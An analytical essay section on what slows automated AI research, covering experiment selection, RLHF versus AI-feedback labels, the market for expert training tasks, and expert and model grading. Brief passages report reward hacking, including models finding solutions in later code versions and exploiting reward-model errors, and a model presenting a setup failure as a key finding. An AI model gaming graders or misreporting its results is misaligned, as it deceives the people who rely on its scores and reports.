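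Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and paid them to read up on the relevant field before they started. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the model was compared with the best attempt. This is a demanding baseline, though it reflects the best of a few people on each task, not the best of all 24.

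Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste as compute efficiency. If the expert's run takes 40 chip-hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed about 17 chip-hours to match the expert's score at 40. The interval is wide because results varied widely between tasks. They have more confidence in the trend, in which the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

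Regardless of how quickly a model reached them, final scores relative to the expert's doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models have improved much more at reaching an expert's result quickly than at going far beyond it.

The tasks also provide a quick and reliable score, which much research lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher didn't know how the work would be scored and got no scores along the way. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the human baseline still came from the ordinary versions. But a halving is about what one would expect if part of the models' apparent taste came from having a good score to optimize.

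In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access label 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most of the better submissions combined known methods, and Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental work of this kind. If so, models could take over much of the choice of experiments without having original ideas.

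Labs could also choose experiments better by predicting their results before running them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment and the earlier scores from the same run, then asked them to predict the experiment's score. The models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Until then, labs will often have to run an experiment to learn its result.

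TasteVal gives every Researcher the problem, so it doesn't test whether that problem was worth solving. The next-step test and the safety project have the same limit. There is therefore strong evidence that AI can replace humans in choosing experiments within a well-scored project, but almost none that it can replace them in dividing chips between projects.

The difference matters for forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which estimates when algorithmic progress would sustain itself. If AI directs every experiment and no research spending goes to people, progress sustains itself for most plausible values of the return to researcher quality. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only for values in the upper half of that range, and for none of them once experiments take more than about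 30% of spending. These results are naive extrapolations from tasks that fit on one chip.

### How long decisions take

A decision can be slow, bad or both, and the two faults have different remedies. Suppose a company approves large tests at a weekly meeting. A proposal that arrives at a random time waits three and a half days on average. If each step of a project needs approval, the project can advance at most one step a week. Cutting the work between meetings from six days to three doesn't speed up the project, because the proposal waits longer for the next meeting. Daily meetings would shorten the wait, but they wouldn't improve the choice of tests, which affects how valuable each step is.

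TasteVal measures only quality, because its multiplier counts the hours when the chip is busy and ignores the time the Researcher spends thinking. The costs give some indication of speed. An expert run cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, compared with $282 for a run with Opus 5.5. The expert figure implies roughly 70 hours of paid time for at most 40 hours of computing. People who deliberate that much over every experiment would leave a chip idle for long stretches unless it had other work.

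A large company would usually have other work for chips that a stalled project leaves idle. On August 7, 2026, soon after a two-week pause in some of its training, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready and could start them on the freed chips within days.

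This is the closest thing to public evidence on the speed of allocation, though it comes from an unusual week. It shows that a lab can reassign chips quickly when a policy forces it to, but not how long a new idea normally waits for approval. The replacement experiments may also have been less valuable than the ones they displaced. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since January 2025, which is evidence against a severe general holdup, but its supply of chips had also grown a lot.

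Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's gives the time from a request for chips to a decision. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Three timestamps would settle much of the question of whether approvals or chips hold up experiments: when a researcher asks for chips, when someone approves the request and when the job starts. A long gap before approval would point to a human limit. If approval is quick but the job then waits in a queue, the company is short of chips, and faster approvals would only make jobs wait longer in that queue.

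## Human preference labels and their replacement by AI feedback

Some experiments can't start until people have produced data for them. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether an answer is helpful or polite, so the developers of the first popular chat models paid people to compare answers. The training method built on these comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in rounds. Each round needs fresh comparisons, so training has to wait for people to make them. AI models can now make most of these comparisons, but AI companies spend more on human data than ever.

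### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a model that can already follow instructions. A labeler writes a prompt, the model produces two answers, and the labeler picks the better one. After collecting many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a separate reward model, which reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a score, r.

Only differences between scores matter. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts a difference into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

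P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labelers' actual choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison, this means reducing the following loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if the scores are reversed, so training changes the model most when it scores the rejected answer much higher.

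In the next step, the chat model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

total reward = r − λD

D measures how much the model's answers differ from the starting model's, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty's strength. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read. The developer then collects comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeats the process.

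### Why labels go stale

A reward model learns from the answers of one version of the chat model. As the chat model improves, it writes kinds of answers the reward model has never seen. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Llama 2*, their paper on a chat model from Meta, that the reward model's accuracy can then fall quickly. They consider it important to gather new comparisons with the latest chat model before each new round of tuning.

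*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's final reward model predicted the labelers' choice 74% of the time for answers from the company's earliest chat model, but only 67% for answers from its latest ones. Good answers are harder to rank because the differences between them are smaller.

The second test checked for overfitting. Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a chat model using only one of the reward models. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the chat model had begun to exploit errors specific to that reward model.

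Labeling adds a delay to every training round, because labelers can't compare the new model's answers until the model exists, and the next reward model can't be trained on their comparisons until they have made them.

### Anthropic's weekly updates and Llama 2's batches

Anthropic first collected about 140,000 comparisons using early models. For the next five weeks or so, it updated its reward models and chat models roughly once a week and gave the labelers the new chat models. This stage added 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. Early in the project, about 20 people on Amazon's piecework site Mechanical Turk supplied some 80% of the data.

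To find out whether the newer comparisons were better or just more numerous, Anthropic trained two chat models on datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the earliest model, and the other was an even mixture from the earliest model, an intermediate stage and the weekly updates. Labelers clearly preferred the chat model trained on the mixture. This shows that comparisons of better answers are more useful for training, but it doesn't show that weekly updates are best, since Anthropic didn't test a slower schedule.

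The weekly rounds delayed Anthropic's best model more than its research. Bai and colleagues ran most of their reported experiments on the older comparisons while labelers were still working on the new ones.

Meta worked on a much larger scale in 2023. It collected over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, about 100,000 a week on average. Each batch let Meta train a more accurate reward model, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, roughly one for every three batches. The reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended.

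Fresh data alone was not enough. The third version became worse at writing rhymes after Meta trained it only on answers sampled from the second. For later versions, Meta also used the best answers from all earlier ones.

Touvron and colleagues also report that Meta reduced one kind of human work during the project. Meta had been paying people to write example answers for the chat model to imitate, but stopped at 27,540 after finding that the model's own answers were often as good. It moved the effort to comparing answers. Meta's next generation of models still depended on repeated human comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new ones in each of six rounds.

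### How long a round takes

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons, about as many as Meta collected in an average week, and each takes five minutes. That is 8,333 hours of work. If each person works 30 hours a week, 500 people would finish in about four days and 1,000 people in about two.

Recruiting, writing guidelines and checking quality add to the labeling time, and having more labelers doesn't shorten them. If these steps take ten days and labeling takes four, doubling the workforce shortens the round only from 14 days to 12. Later rounds are faster because the workforce and guidelines already exist. Thumbs-up signals from users need no recruiting, but they arrive only once a model is in use.

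A developer that changes its mind about what it wants loses some of this advantage. When Anthropic tested its models, it had asked labelers to pick the less harmful answer, and it later suspected that this had produced a lot of data favoring evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". When the company decided that models should explain their objections, its existing comparisons still rewarded evasion. A developer in this position has to collect new labels.

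### Labels made by a model

Anthropic instead wrote down what it wanted and had a model make the comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) lists faster iteration among the reasons for this approach, since changing the objective would no longer require new human labels.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticizes its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The rest is the same as in RLHF. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for training on comparisons made by a model.

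Anthropic replaced only some of its human preference labels with AI feedback, combining 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People also judged the resulting models, making over 18,000 comparisons to test 24 versions.

These judges found the new models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. As a test of label quality, the comparison was biased against the human labels, because Anthropic had told the judges to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones but had collected the human training labels before it made that distinction. The result better supports the claim about faster iteration, because when the new models became too harsh or accusatory, Anthropic rewrote some of the principles and the answers seemed to improve.

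At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small models on either human labels or labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, and asked people to judge the results against a baseline model that had not gone through reinforcement learning.

| Human judgments | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
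| RLHF preferred to the baseline | 73% | 64% | – |
| RLAIF preferred to the baseline | 71% | 63% | – |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% | – |
| Harmless answers: baseline / RLHF / RLAIF | – | – | 64% / 76% / 88% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant on summaries or helpful dialogue, but RLAIF did significantly better on harmless dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

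The AI labeler agreed with people's choices between summaries 78% of the time, while people agree with one another on that dataset 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the AI, because Lee and colleagues kept only the examples where the human labeler had a strong preference. Some AI labelers, especially smaller ones, tended to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues asked for each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results.

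Even with this doubling, AI labeling is fast. If each of the 100,000 comparisons in the illustration takes a model five seconds and a company runs 100 copies of it, labeling every pair in both orders takes less than three hours. People would take about four days, not counting the time to recruit them.

Lee and colleagues also tested direct RLAIF, which removes the labeling round. The AI labeler scores each answer from 1 to 10 during training, so there are no comparisons to collect and no reward model that could become outdated. People preferred its summaries to those from ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time when both methods used a labeler of the same size.

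### Do AI labels copy the labeler's errors?

The main objection to AI labels is that the trained model will inherit the labeler's mistakes. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may amplify the labeler's biases. They would keep expert human labels as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

People make mistakes too, but their mistakes differ somewhat from person to person. If 40% of labelers prefer a confident but wrong answer, the majority still prefers the correct one, and more labels make that clearer. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, 100,000 labels only repeat it. One of Lee and colleagues' experiments suggests that asking the same model again doesn't help much. When they sampled several chains of reasoning from the AI labeler for each comparison and averaged the verdicts, the labeler's agreement with people went down.

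Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the labeler overrates. When Anthropic trained its constitutional models for too long, some began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts.

One reply is that human labels also contain errors that don't average out, because hiring more labelers won't expose the mistakes in an answer that most people find convincing. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own labelers only about 63% of the time. The labelers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on their choices scored a polished but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

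Another reply is that developers can look for the AI's biases and correct them, as Lee and colleagues did with the order of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI labels as a biased stand-in for human ones and points to methods for combining many AI labels with a few good human ones. With a random sample of 1,000 human comparisons, developers can estimate the AI's rate of disagreement with people to within about 3 percentage points. Such a sample would reveal a general preference for long answers, but could easily miss an error that affects one answer in 5,000.

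Larger models are also better labelers. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, the smallest labeler agreed with people 63% of the time and the largest 78%. A labeler doesn't have to be better than the model it trains, apparently because recognizing a better answer is easier than writing one. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used the same model in both roles, and people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

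The evidence that AI labels can replace human labels is convincing for everyday conversation and summaries, where people liked the results of both equally. It is much weaker for expert work. An ordinary judge may not notice a subtle legal error that the AI labeler also missed, so equal ratings from such judges would not show that the labels were equally good.

### From comparisons to tasks

For some skills, developers no longer need a labeler at all. The statistical review describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an external check replaces people's preferences. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 learned from mathematics and coding problems of this kind, and other companies soon adopted the approach.

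Many professional tasks have no such test. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report, explains that AI companies now pay professionals to write detailed standards for a good answer. It follows Katya, a writer who joined several hundred people working for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They invented questions for a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

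An AI grader can use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, to score as many attempts as the developer likes. The rubric does not refer to any particular model's answers, so it stays valid when the model changes. People then define the task instead of judging a model's answers. Experts still need to grade finished work where nobody can write an adequate rubric.

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about these tasks and the simulated software in which models attempt them. The first tasks were in math and coding, and demand is now growing for office work such as filing reports or handling spreadsheets. The most common worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. On a coding problem, for example, it might find the solution in a later version of the same code.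 Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of letting a model try the task, finding out how it cheated and repairing the grader. Extra staff can build more tasks at once but can't do much to shorten this process for each task.

Tasks also go stale as models improve. A model learns from the contrast between its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Better models therefore need a continuing supply of harder tasks.

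Expert-written tasks are easier to prepare in advance than preference comparisons. Labelers need the current model's answers before they can start comparing, whereas an expert can write a difficult accounting task months before any model can do it. The developer then only has to check that the task's difficulty suits the current model. Much of the human work can therefore happen alongside training without delaying it.

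### The market for expert data

Automation has not reduced spending on people. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays financial figures for Mercor that The Information obtained. The company's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from AI developers, and roughly two thirds went to contractors. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models become more capable.

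In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates spending across all suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, not counting what AI companies do themselves, and thinks it could grow more than tenfold by 2030.

Estimates differ on how the cost of human data compares with the cost of computing. Zhu and Kang's conclusion is the title of their post, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Barber and Denain think compute costs far more. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count, because research computing includes many experiments besides the training of the final model.

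Barber and Denain's interviewees usually saw prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and Mechanize, a supplier, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute on each. Human work would then make up 8% to 45% of the combined cost. At these prices, a company that buys cheap, bad tasks risks wasting more on compute than it saves. Mechanize predicts in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that AI developers will turn to full-time experts who spend months building up knowledge and crafting individual tasks. Mechanize would profit from this shift, but its reasoning about wasted compute is sound.

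### Delay or extra cost?

A company can spend a lot on human data without waiting for it, so high spending shows that the data is valuable but not that it slows research. Companies can now avoid the wait for ordinary preference labels, because a model can supply comparable ones in hours. Those that still buy human labels do so mainly where they don't trust the AI's judgment.

Expert tasks are more likely to be a bottleneck. Barber and Denain call creating good tasks and environments a key bottleneck for improving AI's capabilities. One founder of a supplier told them that finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Another said that the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality was what limited the company's revenue.

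The supply of labor seems ample. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. If each worked only ten hours, they would provide 300,000 hours of labor a week, 36 times what the labeling job in the illustration requires. Recruiting can also be very quick once a supplier has a pool of people. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and its managers soon canceled it, which left her waiting for work. When Mercor offered her another project, the introductory meeting was due to start 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening.

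High-quality data is much harder to buy. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on Chinese and American data suppliers, says that AI developers have begun calculating the return on their purchases and blacklisting suppliers that deliver bad data. It adds that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems, after finding substantial flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. Volunteers and companies had long relied on that benchmark despite these flaws, so flaws are probably common in newer, private tasks too.

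A shortage of good tasks probably delays particular skills more than it delays training as a whole. A company that lacks reliable tasks for tax advice can still train its model on code and mathematics, and add tax advice later. The suppliers' figures and interviews don't give the time between ordering a set of tasks and using it, or describe a training run that stood idle for lack of tasks. The claim that better tasks will suddenly speed up progress is also doubtful. Redwood Research mostly dismisses it and expects a succession of such improvements to produce fairly steady progress, though it allows that a breakthrough in making tasks could change this.

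Human expertise might become a tighter limit as AI approaches expert level. Forethought, a research organization, argues that most improvements in training data so far have come from extracting skills that people already had. Beyond expert level, AI will have to produce better demonstrations and tasks than people can supply, which is harder. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because the extra difficulty would be about the same at every stage.

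If successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, a 50% slowdown raises the times to 18, 12 and 8 months, but each advance is still faster than the last. A human step of fixed length would instead set a minimum time for every advance. If each had to wait two months for experts to write new tasks, the times would be 14, 10 and 7.3 months, and no later advance could take less than two months. Forethought's argument therefore depends on AI taking over this work. Forethought expects AI systems to write their own demonstrations, tests and rubrics, with human experts contributing only until AI surpasses them.

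## Expert grading of work that no automatic test can score

Much research ends in something a program can't score, such as a proposal, a chart or an interpretation of results. An expert has to read it and decide whether it is good enough to build on. Epoch AI measures how well AI models do this kind of work by giving them its own staff's tasks and grading the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task.

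### Epoch AI's own work as a test

The approach began when Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes picking tasks that people regularly do at work, judging subjectively how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise to track its progress. The models of the time failed all of Ho's tasks.

Epoch AI published a larger round in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of six models received about the same context as a new hire, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

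In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged models' work by the criteria they would apply to an employee's. A model's score is the share of those criteria that its work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. These two newer models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks, so hand grading revealed a difference that the automatic tests mostly missed.

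A failure from October shows why this work would have been hard to grade with an automatic test. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and the percentage was correct, so it took an expert to see that the failures came from a mistake in the setup. In November's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

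Even a score of 82% does little to shorten the grading, because the errors aren't marked and a person still has to check all of the work. Hong and colleagues note that they would have rejected or sent back the work on every October task if a human had submitted it. Grading time falls when a model does a task well so reliably that people can stop checking it, which has happened once. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step and has dropped the task from the test.

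If Epoch AI removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models can't yet do, which would partly explain the headline result that "none met the standard on any task." The result also depends on the standard used, since two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, though not of an employee, in analyzing a data center.

AI agents have also improved rapidly from low initial scores on other hand-graded tests. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%.

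Testing six models on eleven tasks produces 66 pieces of work to grade. If each took an hour, one expert would need more than eight working days to grade them all, and four experts would need about two. Testing the next six models would produce another 66 pieces.

Adding graders shortens the wait but makes it harder to keep the standard constant, and even one person's standard can shift. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging a three-day AI safety competition with 234 entries. The organizers expected each report to take 20 to 30 minutes, including written feedback, so grading every entry once would take 78 to 117 hours. Schipper read seven of his eight reports in one evening, and a script he used to check his consistency showed that his standard had slipped by three quarters of a level along the way.

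### TASTE and the search for a model judge

An AI company could avoid most expert grading if a model could do it instead. But in Hong's study, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model that grades its own research might approve work that an expert would send back.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using the opinion of experienced researchers as the standard. In this field, it may take months to find out whether an idea was good, and some questions concern future systems that nobody can test yet.

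Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what question might have led to each one. The team discarded poor questions and added some of their own, which left 45, and the same model wrote three proposals for each. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four readers, who read it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

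Before discussion, when two of the researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 49% after discussion, but 68% among the post-discussion judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence.

These rates also allow a rough estimate of how often a single expert is right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, each expert identifies it with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

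agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% implies that a, the chance that one expert picks the better proposal, is about 62%. One expert's opinion after a quick reading of an ordinary pair of proposals is therefore only a little better than a guess. A laboratory would lose little by replacing this judgment with a model's.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only clear cases, in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

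The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in nineteen tests out of twenty, so even this result is only narrowly better than chance. The other leading models' scores could not be distinguished from chance. Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, however, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

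Two biases explain some of the errors. Models changed their answer depending on which proposal came first, and their stated probability moved by up to 25 percentage points. They also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, but with only 18 such pairs, that is about three more correct answers.

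Examples of the researchers' judgments helped some models but not others. The models' written justifications suggest that this is because they often looked for techniques a particular researcher seemed to like, which is a poor guide to whether the next proposal is good.

One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The published timings support the point about the researchers, who each had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, a total of 10 minutes per proposal. A company deciding how to spend months of work would presumably review proposals more carefully. Its experts might then agree more often, and so might its models. *TASTE* is therefore better evidence about how experts and models screen proposals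 quickly than about their most careful judgment.

### Steering research with a 60% judge

To see what a judge of this quality would do to a research program, suppose that the experts' answers in TASTE are correct and that the accuracy rates carry over to real decisions. The earlier calculation for choosing which ideas get chips used r, the correlation between a judge's estimates and the true values. If both follow bell curves, r also determines how often the judge picks the better of two random ideas:

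share of correct choices = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here arcsin is the inverse sine, in radians. A judge who is right 60% of the time has an r of 0.31, and one who is right 77% of the time has an r of 0.75.

| Judge | Wrong choices per 100 pairs | r | Average value of the best 20 of 400 ideas | Chance of five right choices in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Best model in TASTE | 40 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 8% |
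| Expert | 23 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 27% |

The model captures about 40% as much value as the expert, again measured in standard deviations above the average idea. Its disadvantage grows when each choice depends on the one before, as when one experiment's result determines the next question. The expert is more than three times as likely as the model to get five such choices right.

The table inflates both judges' accuracy because TASTE contains only pairs that an expert found easy to separate. But the experts' answers are sometimes wrong, and correcting for that with the formula for agreement would raise the expert's accuracy to about 87% and the model's to about 64%, widening the gap.

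A weak judge could still save experts a lot of reading. An expert who spends ten minutes on each of 400 proposals needs 67 hours. If the model first cuts the list to 100, the expert needs 17 hours, and the 20 ideas chosen have an average value of about 1.4, compared with 1.55 when the expert reads everything. Cutting the list at random would give about 1.05. These estimates assume that the model and the expert make unrelated mistakes. They also assume that the model is better than chance, which the November rerun puts in doubt.

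The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. As with AI preference labels, asking the same judge again would not correct a consistent bias. If the judge favored proposals that stick closely to the question, good ideas that challenge the question would lose in every cycle. People would have to notice the pattern themselves, probably by reading a sample of the rejected proposals.

### GDPval's automated grader

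Finished work gives a judge more evidence than a proposal does. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts in fields from finance to law to retail designed the tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI on professional work. These experts had an average of 14 years' experience, and their tasks would take a person four to seven hours on average. AI models and other experts did the tasks, and a third group of experts compared the results without knowing which came from AI.

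These graders often disagreed too. They preferred the same piece of work only 70% of the time, according to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors. OpenAI also built an automated grader on its model GPT-5. According to the research notes *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

| Test | What the judge compares | Model's agreement with experts | Experts' agreement with each other |
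|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Proposals for research | 60% | 77% |
| GDPval | Finished professional work | 66% | 71% |

The gap is 17 points in TASTE and only 5 in GDPval. The most likely reason is that a careful reader can find the mistakes in a finished spreadsheet or legal memo, whereas the main fault of a proposal may be that nobody would learn anything from the experiment. The two tests also used different methods to choose their pairs, so the exact gaps are not comparable.

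GDPval is less encouraging for AI research because its automated grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, and an AI company most needs to grade the output of its own latest models. Agreement was also highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a person's. Grading gets harder for both people and automated graders as the work improves, just as Anthropic's reward models were less accurate on answers from its better chat models.

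An average rate of agreement can also hide rare disasters. Justified Posteriors reports that 2.7% of the tasks AI lost involved a catastrophic error, such as recommending fraud or insulting a customer. A grader that agreed with experts on most work but missed these errors could look adequate on average and still be unsafe to use alone. In research, the equivalent might be a contaminated dataset that makes a year of results meaningless.

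### When the graders know the answer

Someone who has already worked on a research question is often the best judge of a new result on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers judged the results and rejected both.

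Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may prefer results that resemble their own. But the outcome fits Epoch AI's findings that models were good at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis and poor at designing informative experiments and interpreting them. This kind of grading is also limited because agents doing new research will mostly take on unanswered questions, where a judge will have to work out what a good answer looks like while reading the agent's.

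Experts can also misgrade answers when they have a reference solution. *TheoPhysEval*, which Chandra and colleagues published in October 2026, consists of 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, at an average cost of under $3. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

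Here the model's answers had become more accurate than the answer key, and people had to recheck only the questions on which the two differed. If they differ on 6 questions out of 50 and each takes an expert a day to recheck, the work takes 6 days, compared with 50 to redo everything. This method misses the questions on which the model and the key made the same mistake, because nobody rechecks them. It also requires answers short enough to compare. If an expert's and a model's judgments differ on whether a research proposal is promising, redoing a calculation can't settle which is right.

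### Scoring rules and proof checkers

Grading stops delaying research when people can turn their judgment into a scoring rule before the work begins. In Anthropic's project on weaker models supervising stronger ones, the agents could test an idea, read the score and try the next one without waiting for a person to grade it. If an expert had needed ten minutes to grade each of 1,000 attempts, the grading would have taken about 167 hours.

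Even after writing the rule, people still have to judge the work at the end. The score measured success only in the smaller setting, so it could not have shown that the agents' result would not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Results on the messy tasks in TasteVal also suggested that good performance with a score does not reliably predict good performance without one.

Mathematics has the most dependable rule of this kind. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a proof follows logically from earlier lines, so an expert who trusts the checker doesn't need to read the steps. The proof first has to be written in a formal language, which used to take mathematicians years for a major theorem. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30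 hours.

People still have to read the theorem statement in a formal proof, because a proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows from certain definitions but doesn't check whether those definitions match what mathematicians meant. Reading the statement is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the claim takes one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

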